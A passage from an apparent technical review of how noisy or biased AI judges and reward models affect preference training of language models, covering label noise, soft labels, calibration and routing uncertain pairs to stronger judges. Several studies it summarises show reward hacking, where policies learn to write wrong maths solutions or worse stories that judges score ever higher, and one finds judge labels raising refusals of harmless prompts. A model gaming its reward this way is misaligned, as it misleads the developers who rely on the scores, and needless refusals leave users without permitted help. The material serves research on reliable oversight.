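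Flipping a whole group is also an unusually mild kind of error. It turns each reward $r_i$ into $1-r_i$, which reverses every advantage but keeps its size. As with flipped preference labels, $1-2e$ of the average push remains, so the update still points the right way on average at any error rate below 50 percent. (This leaves out the code-block penalty and GRPO's limit on the size of each update.)

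Errors on single solutions do more damage than errors that flip a whole group's rewards. When all 16 solutions to a problem are correct, their rewards tie, and flipping them all leaves them tied, so the policy learns nothing from the group either way. If each solution instead has an independent 10 percent chance of an error, the chance of at least one false failure is 81 percent. When exactly one correct solution is marked as a failure, GRPO gives it an advantage of −3.87.

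The results fit this explanation. At a 10 percent error rate, whole-group errors lowered the best score by at most 1.4 points for Qwen3 8B and a second model, GLM4 9B. Errors on single solutions or single test results lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points, a larger drop than in the main experiment at 30 percent. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs each, but they limit how far the table's results apply to AI judges. A judge is unlikely to reverse all its verdicts on a prompt at once and more likely to misjudge one response in a group, the kind of error that lowered scores more.

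The experiment gives weaker evidence about learning speed than about final performance. Plesner and colleagues cite a prediction by Rad and colleagues that errors mainly slow learning as long as the reward remains better than chance. Clean training and training with 10 percent whole-group errors both reached their best scores after an average of 209 steps, with standard deviations of about 60 steps. Qwen3 8B took 229 to 249 steps with the other kinds of error. The standard deviations are too large to rule out a moderate slowdown. A policy that learns more slowly can also reach the same final score if training lasts long enough, so the table doesn't show what would happen in a shorter training run.

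### Comparisons from a weak judge

A study of DPO found much less tolerance for errors. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used a small model to supervise a larger one. In one setting, Gemma 2B wrote example solutions to school maths problems, many of them wrong. Mistral 7B learned to imitate these solutions through supervised fine-tuning, then went through several rounds of DPO on pairs of its own responses, with a judge built from Gemma 2B choosing the better response in each pair. DPO training used only the 15 percent of comparisons where this judge was most confident.

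DPO gave little or no improvement over supervised fine-tuning, and more rounds made the policy worse. The table shows accuracy on the maths problems for DPO and the two constant-rate losses described in the theory section. The last row shows iterative label refinement, the team's method.

| Method | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 35.9% | 35.3% |
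| Noise-corrected DPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

When Chowdhury and colleagues flipped labels at random, the noise-corrected loss matched training on clean labels. But it was no better than plain DPO in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, who suggest that this is because their judge's errors are systematic rather than random.

The judge's comparisons contained useful information. In iterative label refinement, the judge compares an existing example solution with a new one from the fine-tuned model, and the new one replaces the old if the judge prefers it. A fresh copy of the model is then trained on the updated examples. This improved accuracy with the same weak judge. DPO on pairs of an example solution and a model response still lowered accuracy from 36.3 to 34.8 percent, so easier comparisons alone don't explain the advantage.

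The team traced DPO's failure to the constant $\beta$, which controls how close the policy stays to its starting point. When perfect comparisons replaced the judge's, a small $\beta$ worked best because it let the policy move far enough to unlearn the errors in the examples. With the weak judge, a small $\beta$ lowered accuracy. Only a large $\beta$ gave any gain, but it kept the policy close to the flawed model it started from.

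### Why the two results differ

Several differences in design could explain why one study tolerated 20 percent errors and the other saw almost no benefit from DPO.

The kind of error probably matters most. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, regardless of the solutions' content, so the errors tended to cancel out. The Gemma judge's errors depended on the responses. The policy also trained twice per round on the same stored labels, so a wrong label pushed it in the same wrong direction both times.

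The judge was also trained on different kinds of pairs from those it compared during DPO. Each training pair contained a correct solution and a poor one from a partly trained Gemma 2B. Each DPO pair contained two responses from the larger Mistral 7B, which could both be wrong or differ only in a detail. The judge's error rate on the DPO pairs may therefore have been much higher than 20 percent.

The models also had different starting points. Qwen3 8B had a lot of easy improvement available, some of it from just learning to finish its answer in the required format, while Mistral 7B had already learned errors from the examples. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because DPO improved the same Mistral model when the comparisons were perfect. The training method may also matter, since one study used GRPO and the other used DPO.

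A smaller experiment by Plesner and colleagues keeps the task and the policy fixed and replaces the random errors with those of an AI judge. The judge read each solution and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of the correct solutions, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. The experiment had only one run per judge, and the judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made. Still, the decline under the smaller judge looks more like the DPO result than like training with random flips.

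### A two-point gain in agreement

If errors matter this much, a judge that agrees more often with people should train a better policy. Lee and colleagues ran an early test of this by labelling the same pairs of summaries with two prompts. The first asked only which summary was better, and its labels matched human choices 76.1 percent of the time. The second defined a good summary and had the judge reason first, which raised agreement to 78.0 percent. People preferred summaries from the policy trained with the second prompt over those from the other policy 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after a correction for length.

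Two policies are too few to establish how much win rate rises with agreement. A straight line through the two results gains almost five points of win rate for each point of agreement, but a line can fit any two points, and this one predicts a win rate above 100 percent once agreement rises by 11 points. Besides changing agreement, the second prompt probably changed which pairs the judge got wrong, because it told the judge to consider coherence, accuracy and coverage. That could affect the policy even if agreement had stayed the same.

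Other results in the same paper suggest a much weaker relationship between judge agreement and win rate. Agreement was only 62.7 percent for a much smaller judge, compared with 78.0 percent for the large one. Yet people preferred the policy trained with the smaller judge to the fine-tuned starting model 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the policy trained with the large judge, and this difference wasn't statistically significant. That is about 0.2 points of win rate per point of agreement, whereas the win rates for the two prompts, 63 and 67 percent, imply about 2. What appears to be the same set-up, the large judge with the longer prompt, scored 71 percent in one evaluation and 67 in the other, so variation between evaluations may be as large as the effect of the prompt.

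The first prompt's labels also produced the more accurate reward model, which matched held-out human choices 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for the model trained on the second prompt's labels. A developer who chose between the prompts by reward model accuracy would have ended up with the worse policy.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found a similar reversal in a much larger set of experiments, this time with judges that labelled fresh pairs throughout training. The task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

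The study used pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the story with more votes as the winner. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of these pairs as a *reference judge*, which matched the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. It then used the reference judge's labels on about 22,000 further pairs to train ten smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each of five sizes, one judge gave only a verdict and the other reasoned first. The reasoning judge matched the reference judge more often at every size.

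Each policy was then trained with online DPO. It wrote two stories per prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The pair was used for training if the verdicts added up to a preference for one story and discarded if they cancelled out. An invalid verdict counted as zero, so one valid verdict could still decide a pair.

The reference judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the study used the results to give the policies Elo ratings. The table shows the lead of the policy trained by the answer-only judge, based on each policy's highest rating. The last column converts that lead into the share of comparisons the policy should win.

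| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in Elo (95% interval) | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

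Training with an answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the difference excludes zero. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the ratings. Each row compares one training run with another, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

The same pattern appeared when the study saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that matched the reference judge on 79.2 percent of fixed pairs trained a better policy than the final version, which matched it on 82.3 percent.

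A judge's rating of the policy can also keep rising as the policy gets worse. In a separate comparison with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The two rating scales aren't comparable with each other.

Larger judges generally helped. With answer-only judges, the highest rating for a 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 1,488 with a judge of the same size to 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

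### How accuracy and training value can come apart

Accuracy treats every error alike, whereas DPO does not. Let $m$ be the reward margin in favour of the truly better response. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ with the right label and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ with the wrong one, and the difference between their gradients is

$$\sigma(m)\nabla m+\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\nabla m=\nabla m$$

A judge error changes the update by $\nabla m$, which depends on the pair. If the two responses are identical, $\nabla m$ is zero and the error does no harm. If they differ a lot, the effect can be large, and the effects of many errors with similar gradients add up. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore produce quite different policies. Discarding the pairs on which a judge contradicts itself adds another difference, because judges that contradict themselves on different pairs leave the policy with different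 training data.

The study doesn't establish that this caused the reversal. It also can't show that reasoning makes judges worse for training, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently. Supervised fine-tuning taught the answer-only judges to copy the reference judge's verdicts, while GRPO rewarded the reasoning judges for reaching the right verdict. Because that reward didn't depend on the reasoning, a judge could learn arguments that work on Reddit stories and fail on the policy's stories. Zhang and colleagues found that a small judge trained better policies when it gave its verdict before its critique, which is consistent with reasoning making judges worse for training, but the cause is uncertain there too.

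The reference judge is a more serious problem because it answers without reasoning and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as all the smaller judges. On new kinds of story, the answer-only judges may share its preferences, including ones that people don't have. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line. A person who read many of these stories would presumably object, but comparing two stories at a time gives a judge no basis for penalizing the repetition.

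A small follow-up used a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best policies in two of the settings. The new judge preferred the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5 percent, with an interval from 42 to 63 percent. Based on their Elo leads in those settings, the answer-only policies should have won about 60. Two judges will disagree on some pairs, but even if the new judge had contradicted the reference judge on a random quarter of the 80 pairs, the answer-only policies should have won about 50. The follow-up is too small to show which policies are better, but it suggests that the answer-only policies' advantage depends partly on the judge.

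### Noise and bias in training

More samples average out a judge's noise but not its bias, and the bias can matter more as training goes on. Early on, the true reward may be easy to raise and so account for most of the update. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, less true reward is left to gain, and training increasingly favours whatever the judge is biased towards. This would explain why a policy can improve at first and then decline, as the one trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge of Python code did.

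Bias can also show up when two sets of labels differ on only a minority of pairs. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to label 443 pairs of responses to sensitive-sounding prompts in two ways. In one, the model acted as an ordinary judge and gave a verdict on each response. In the other, it only recorded attributes, such as the prompt's topic and whether the response was a refusal, and fixed rules turned these into a preference. The two methods chose different winners in 93 pairs, or 21 percent.

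The team trained Gemma-4-12B-it with DPO five times on each set of labels. They then measured how often the resulting models refused 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 655 toxic prompts.

| Policy | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Trained on rule-based labels | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| Trained on judge labels | 45.6% | 84.8% |

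The policies trained on judge labels refused harmless prompts more often, by 5.11 percentage points (interval 4.69 to 5.53). There was no detectable difference on toxic prompts.

Random disagreement would probably have had a smaller effect. Reversing 21 percent of the rule-based labels at random would have left $1-2\times0.21$, or 58 percent, of their average training signal. Training on the rule-based labels lowered refusals of harmless prompts by 4.7 points, so the randomly altered labels should have lowered them by roughly 2.7 points. The judge labels didn't lower them at all. The calculation is rough because refusal rates needn't change in proportion to the training signal, but it suggests that the 93 disagreements tended to favour refusals.

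Neither set of labels is ground truth. When Lyu and Rahmani compared the recorded attributes with human annotations on other prompts, the model was right only 76 percent of the time about whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions. They also took the 443 pairs from a set selected with the rule-based method, and they designed the comparison after seeing their main results. The refusal measure is based on typical phrases near the start of a response, so it doesn't show whether the additional answers were helpful or even complete. The experiment does show that the choice between two plausible label sources can measurably change a policy's behaviour, even with only 443 pairs.

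### When training raises the judge's error rate

Plesner and colleagues kept the rate of random errors constant throughout each run, but a real judge's error rate can rise as the policy learns to write whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured this with GRPO on school maths problems. The judges assessed one solution at a time, without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's probability that the solution was correct. Wang calibrated these probabilities on the untrained policies' solutions. For the measurements, Wang counted a solution as accepted if the judge scored it above a fixed threshold, which 80 percent of correct solutions exceeded before training.

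The table shows results for three judges from the Qwen2.5 family. The first two pairs of figures compare the start of training with step 150 on held-out problems. The last pair compares the start with steps 101 to 150 on the policy's training samples.

| Policy | Judge | Solutions accepted | Solutions correct | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
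| 0.5B | 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 56% → 98% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 36% → 78% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |

The judges' acceptance rate rose in every row, while true accuracy stayed flat or fell. With the smaller policy, even the best of these judges went from accepting 16 percent of wrong solutions to accepting 47 percent. Calibration before training didn't prevent this, because it was measured on the original policy's solutions.

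Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward to check whether the recipe was at fault. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their errors. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with a perfect reward, so its flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter judge is weak evidence against that judge. But the recipe doesn't explain the smaller policy's fall from 33 to 9 percent under the smallest judge, because its accuracy with the perfect reward ended at 32 percent.

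In the first 50 steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled solutions rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one, but the accuracy of each policy's most probable solutions barely changed. Training had mostly made the policies choose those solutions more consistently, without making them better. A developer who looked only at samples from training might have thought the judges were working.

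In this study, unlike the creative-writing one, a judge's performance before training helped predict the outcome. Wang used AUROC to measure how well each judge separated the untrained policy's correct solutions from its wrong ones. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, a higher AUROC was associated with a smaller rise in the share of wrong solutions accepted (rank correlation −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The results of the two studies may differ because Wang tested the judges on the policy's own solutions, while the creative-writing study tested them on stories by people. But the prediction was far from exact. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families, the share of wrong solutions accepted rose by between 37 and 85 percent of the maximum possible increase.

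## What happens when uncertain pairs are dropped, softened or re-judged

A developer who can identify the doubtful labels can soften them, drop them or get a better verdict on them. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, dropping the uncertain pairs raised the dataset's value from the equivalent of 212 perfect labels to 294. Only training experiments can show how much this gain in label quality improves the policy.

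### Softening the label

Anthropic tried softening in its 2022 work on Constitutional AI. When the judge answered without reasoning, using its probabilities as soft labels worked much better than using hard labels. When the judge reasoned first, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so Anthropic clamped them, lowering anything above 0.6 to 0.6 and raising anything below 0.4 to 0.4. A looser clamp, at 0.2 and 0.8, helped less. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

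Clamping a judge's probability from 0.999 to 0.6 reduces the initial gradient on the reward margin from 0.499 to 0.1, and the gradient reaches zero at a margin of 0.41 instead of 6.9. If nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, clamping gives nearly every pair a label of equal strength, as label smoothing with a flip rate of 0.4 would. This makes the rewards less extreme, but it can't identify which pairs were close.

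*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead puts the judge probability inside the DPO loss. The method replaces the winner's likelihood with a weighted geometric mean of both responses' likelihoods, using weights $p$ and $1-p$, and swaps the weights for the loser. Here $p$ is the order-averaged probability of the labelled winner. Taking logarithms, the two mixtures differ by $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ times the original difference, so the loss for one pair is

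$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big)$$

where $m$ is DPO's reward margin. The push on the margin is $(2p-1)\,[1-\sigma((2p-1)m)]$. At $m=0$ this equals $p-0.5$, the same as for a soft label, but the two methods soon diverge. For a pair at 0.55, the soft label's push reaches zero at a margin of 0.20 and then reverses. The geometric version is still pushing with 0.0475 at a margin of 1, barely less than the 0.05 it started with.

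To compare the losses, the team trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from a much larger judge, PaLM 2-L. Most of the judge's probabilities on standard datasets were above 0.95, so the team built pairs with more closely matched answers. The table shows how often each trained model's answer beat one from PaLM 2-L.

| Task | Hard labels | Soft labels | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
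| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, without the most confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, mostly less confident labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Geometric averaging beat hard labels by 1.5 to 2.7 points, while ordinary soft labels did worse than hard labels on five of the six tasks. Both softened losses start with the same relative weights, so they probably differ because ordinary soft labels stop widening the gap between the two responses too early. The constant $\beta$ may also matter, since on the planning task geometric averaging worked best at 0.3 and hard-label DPO at 0.1.

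The policies trained on ordinary soft labels were the best, on average, at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer, but they still wrote worse plans.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's experience, but the training methods differ. Anthropic trained a reward model on soft labels, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce high-reward responses. Even a small reward gap pushes the policy toward the higher-reward response. DPO trains the policy directly on the soft labels, which limit how far it moves.

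The win rates also depend heavily on one model, PaLM 2-L, which produced the labels, wrote the competing answers and, in an instruction-tuned version, judged the results. A policy that had learned PaLM 2-L's biases would do well on this test.

### Calibrating the reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used probabilities as rewards in GRPO. Their judge has about 26 billion parameters and writes no text. It reads a maths problem and one answer, then gives a probability that the answer is correct, averaged over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". Two fitted numbers turn this average $p$ into the reward:

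$$r=\sigma\big(1.036\,\operatorname{logit}(p)-0.556\big)$$

A raw probability of 0.8 becomes 0.71, and 0.5 becomes 0.36. The two numbers came from 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models and stayed fixed during training. Training used Dr. GRPO, so a small difference in reward causes only a small update.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with each of four rewards and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

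| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, token probabilities | 75.5% |
| Decision judge | 76.8% |
| Checking against the correct answer | 76.9% |

Training with the decision judge worked as well as training with the answer key, even though the judge had no access to the correct answers. The random reward gave no clear improvement, so the gain didn't come from the training procedure alone.

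But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because no run used uncorrected probabilities. Both judges used the same underlying model, the same order-averaging and the same kind of two-number correction. Only the decision judge had extra training in giving probabilities over a set of options; the ordinary judge's came straight from its next-token probabilities. The comparison between the two judges is also inconclusive, because the interval for the 1.3-point gap runs from −0.5 to 3.1.

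The decision judge was better calibrated on the policy's own answers than the ordinary judge, with an expected calibration error of 0.074 compared with 0.141. When exactly one answer in a group of eight was correct, the decision judge gave it the top score 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the ordinary judge. Many updates couldn't benefit from this, because in 57 percent of groups the answers were all correct or all wrong.

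The judges in Wang's experiments were calibrated before training but still accepted more and more wrong solutions. In this study, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. Relative size doesn't explain the difference, since one of Wang's judges was 14 times as large as its policy and this one is about 15 times as large. The newer judge may be better at maths, and the training was also shorter.

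Calibration got worse when the team trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. The judge's mean probability was 0.28, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct, compared with 36 percent in the calibration set. That drop would produce this error even if the judge assessed each answer as well as before. It lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.01, so an answer with a corrected probability of 0.5 would be right only about 27 percent of the time. A shift in the opposite direction would also explain why the rewards were slightly too low on the full training set, where the policy solved most problems.

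On the hard problems, the reward also gave partial credit for how far a solution got before its first error. The policy reached 74.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 percent when it trained on the same problems with the answer key, a gap small enough that it could be chance. The team suggested recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers but hadn't yet tried it in training.

Each result comes from one run with one small policy, and repeated evaluations of the same model differed by about a point. The judge needed its own graphics card, and scoring took 146 seconds of each 340-second step. Since the judge scored single maths answers, the study doesn't show how well the method would work for open-ended comparisons.

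### Dropping close pairs

The case for dropping uncertain pairs is that judges make more mistakes on them. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately LLaMA-3.3-70B labelled pairs of summaries for which human annotators had rated their confidence from 1 to 9. The judge was less accurate on pairs where the annotators were less confident. Because the study used human confidence, this doesn't show that the judge's own probabilities would have identified the same pairs.

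Filtering by confidence can't remove errors that the judge makes confidently. SCOPE, the method for accepting only confident verdicts, lowered the error rate of the labels it kept, but that study didn't train a policy on them. Ye and colleagues ran DPO on only their weak judge's most confident comparisons and found little or no improvement.

Filtering also changes which prompts the policy learns from. Suppose half of the 1,000 pairs come from hard prompts, and those prompts supply 350 of the 400 uncertain pairs. Dropping the uncertain pairs leaves 450 pairs from easy prompts and 150 from hard ones, so the hard prompts' share of training falls from a half to a quarter. By the squared-margin arithmetic, the 350 dropped labels were worth only 3.5 perfect labels, while the 150 that remain are worth 73.5. Most of the damage therefore comes from the smaller share of hard prompts. The developer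 could restore the even split by counting each remaining hard pair three times or by collecting three times as many pairs from hard prompts.

Neither remedy makes the remaining pairs typical. On a hard proof, a judge may be confident only when one answer breaks off halfway. From the filtered data, the policy would learn to finish its proofs but not to get them right. Some prompts may have no confident pairs, leaving nothing to count more often.

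A developer could instead use the reference model as a filter, dropping a pair if that model assigns a higher probability to the response labelled worse. Suppose the judge is right on 60 percent of pairs, the reference model's ranking is right on 65 percent, and their errors are independent. The two agree on 53 percent of pairs, and 74 percent of those labels are right. Without the filter, 1,000 labels are worth as much as 40 perfect labels; with it, they are worth as much as 118. But the reference model's rankings alone would be worth 90, so much of the gain is information the policy already had. The filter also removes every pair that could have corrected one of the reference model's mistakes.

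### Leaving the hard pairs until last

Lin and colleagues kept the hard pairs but put them at the end. They built their training pairs in four stages:

1. An answer the model wrote when asked for a good one, against an answer it wrote when asked for a bad one.
2. An ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one.
3. A deliberately good answer against an ordinary one.
4. Two ordinary answers, with LLaMA-3.3-70B choosing the winner.

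Only the last stage needs a judge, which cuts the number of labels by three quarters. In the other stages, the labels are right only if the instructions worked. When GPT-4o checked the second and third stages, it preferred the supposed loser in 4 to 9 percent of pairs written by LLaMA-3-8B and in 11 to 15 percent of those written by the smaller Gemma-1-2B.

The team trained a reward model on the pairs in this order and then trained the policy with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained LLaMA-3-8B policy to the base model. "Ordinary pairs" are pairs like those in the fourth stage.

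| Pairs used to train the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only good against bad | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Only ordinary pairs, unsorted | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Only ordinary pairs, easy to hard | 89% | 91% | 90% |
| Four stages, easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Four stages, random order | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Four stages, hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

The setup in the first row is the closest this study comes to dropping the hard pairs. It produced worse policies than unsorted ordinary pairs, except with Gemma, where the two were about equal. Easy pairs have cleaner labels, but they may not train the reward model to distinguish between the similar answers that a policy produces.

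Training on the same four kinds of pair from easy to hard gave win rates 11 to 13 points higher than training from hard to easy. This may be because easy pairs are a good start, as the theory of curriculum learning suggests. It may also be because the last stage affects the reward model most, and the easy-to-hard order ends on ordinary pairs, which resemble the comparisons the model makes during reinforcement learning. A run that began with thoroughly mixed pairs and ended on ordinary ones could distinguish between these explanations.

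Sorting doesn't always improve results either. In the third row, pairs are sorted by the reward gap that the model in training assigns them. When a separate, much larger reward model was used to sort them instead, LLaMA's win rates on harmlessness and helpfulness were 3 points lower than with unsorted pairs.

The four-stage method also raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 1.8 points across three base models. Training on unsorted ordinary pairs lowered each model's score by about 1.5 points.

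### Asking a stronger judge

Dropping or softening uncertain pairs treats true ties, like the bread pair, the same as pairs where the judge lacks knowledge, like the drug pair. Probing a judge's activations and removing preference cycles can also repair labels, but these methods use only what the first judge already computed, while a stronger judge can add knowledge.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast reward model that compares two responses with DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before its verdict. The reward model is based on Llama-3.1-8B and learned from about 6,800 human-labelled pairs. It estimates the reward difference between two responses, along with an uncertainty

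$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features of the pair and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training pairs covered well, so $u$ is close to 1 for familiar pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

Unlike an uncertain band, this rule is meant to select pairs unfamiliar to the reward model rather than close calls, much as Lail's method is. An unfamiliar pair goes to DeepSeek-R1 even if the reward model strongly prefers one response. A familiar kind of near-tie stays with the reward model, even at a probability of 0.5, because a second opinion would probably add little.

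Xu and colleagues compared it with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
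| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending only the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 used 42.5 percent of the calls and brought 86 percent of the possible gain. On the harder RM-Bench, 44.1 percent of the calls brought 69 percent of the gain. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones: sending 42.5 percent of RewardBench took 609 seconds with uncertain pairs and 541 with random pairs. The reward model alone took 107 seconds, and sending every pair took 1,113.

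The effect on a trained policy was much smaller. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO in which a response's advantage is its average reward difference from the others:

$$A_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d_{ij}$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses to the prompt, and $d_{ij}$ is the reward difference between responses $i$ and $j$, from whichever judge handled that pair.

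| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 9.0%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| 9.3%, random | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Sending 18.3 percent of the pairs, about 21,000 comparisons, to a much better judge raised the Arena-Hard score by 1.7 points over the reward model alone. All three uncertainty thresholds improved the score. But when the pairs were chosen at random, two of the three settings scored below the reward model alone, even though they also used the better judge for some pairs. Either these scores vary by a point or more between runs, or mixing the two judges' verdicts lowers the score.

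The second explanation is plausible because the judges use different scales. The reward model outputs a graded difference, but DeepSeek-R1 outputs only a winner or a tie, and the method treats a winner as almost certainly better. If that probability is 0.99, the reward difference is 4.6. A response that beats three others by 1 has an advantage of 1, but if DeepSeek-R1 judges one of those pairs and picks the same winner, the advantage rises to 2.2. Sending a pair to DeepSeek-R1 therefore also increases its weight in training. A developer could avoid this by calibrating DeepSeek-R1's verdicts to the reward model's scale.

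The two sets of results also come from different pairs. The benchmarks measure how well DeepSeek-R1 corrects the reward model on fixed pairs, but the study doesn't report how accurate either model is on the policy's own responses. A small policy gain could mean that few of the rerouted labels changed, or that the corrections did little to improve the policy.

### Choosing pairs before labelling

If labels are expensive, a developer might prefer to choose informative pairs before asking the judge anything. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested this idea, known as *active learning*, in online DPO. In each round the policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and the team either picked pairs at random or selected them in two steps. The selection first took the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as

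$$H(x)\approx-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_M$ are the policy's responses to prompt $x$. High entropy means that the policy finds its own responses improbable, so many different ones are possible. From those prompts, the selection then took the pairs with the largest reward margin according to the policy.

The table shows results for harmlessness training, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the win rate over the starting model, first with random pairs, then with selected pairs. Skywork, Beaver and DeBERTa are reward models, and DeBERTa is the weakest of the three.

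| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% / 78.5% | 85.1% / 66.4% | 68.5% / 65.1% |
| Skywork | 77.1% / 72.7% | 60.9% / 61.5% | 73.6% / 72.7% |
| Beaver | 86.3% / 87.5% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 54.9% / 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7% / 96.5% | 97.9% / 96.7% | 78.9% / 97.4% |

Selection beat random pairs in six of the 12 settings, as often as chance would predict. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs gave the higher win rate for every policy. Selection also made each cycle of collecting pairs and updating the policy take 181 seconds instead of 9.

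All three large wins for selection occurred because some of the runs with random pairs collapsed. When Beaver judged random pairs, Gemma-2B's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across the three runs. That spread is consistent with two runs being fine and one losing almost 30 points. With selected pairs, accuracy barely changed. The results with DeBERTa as the judge show the same pattern for Gemma and Llama.

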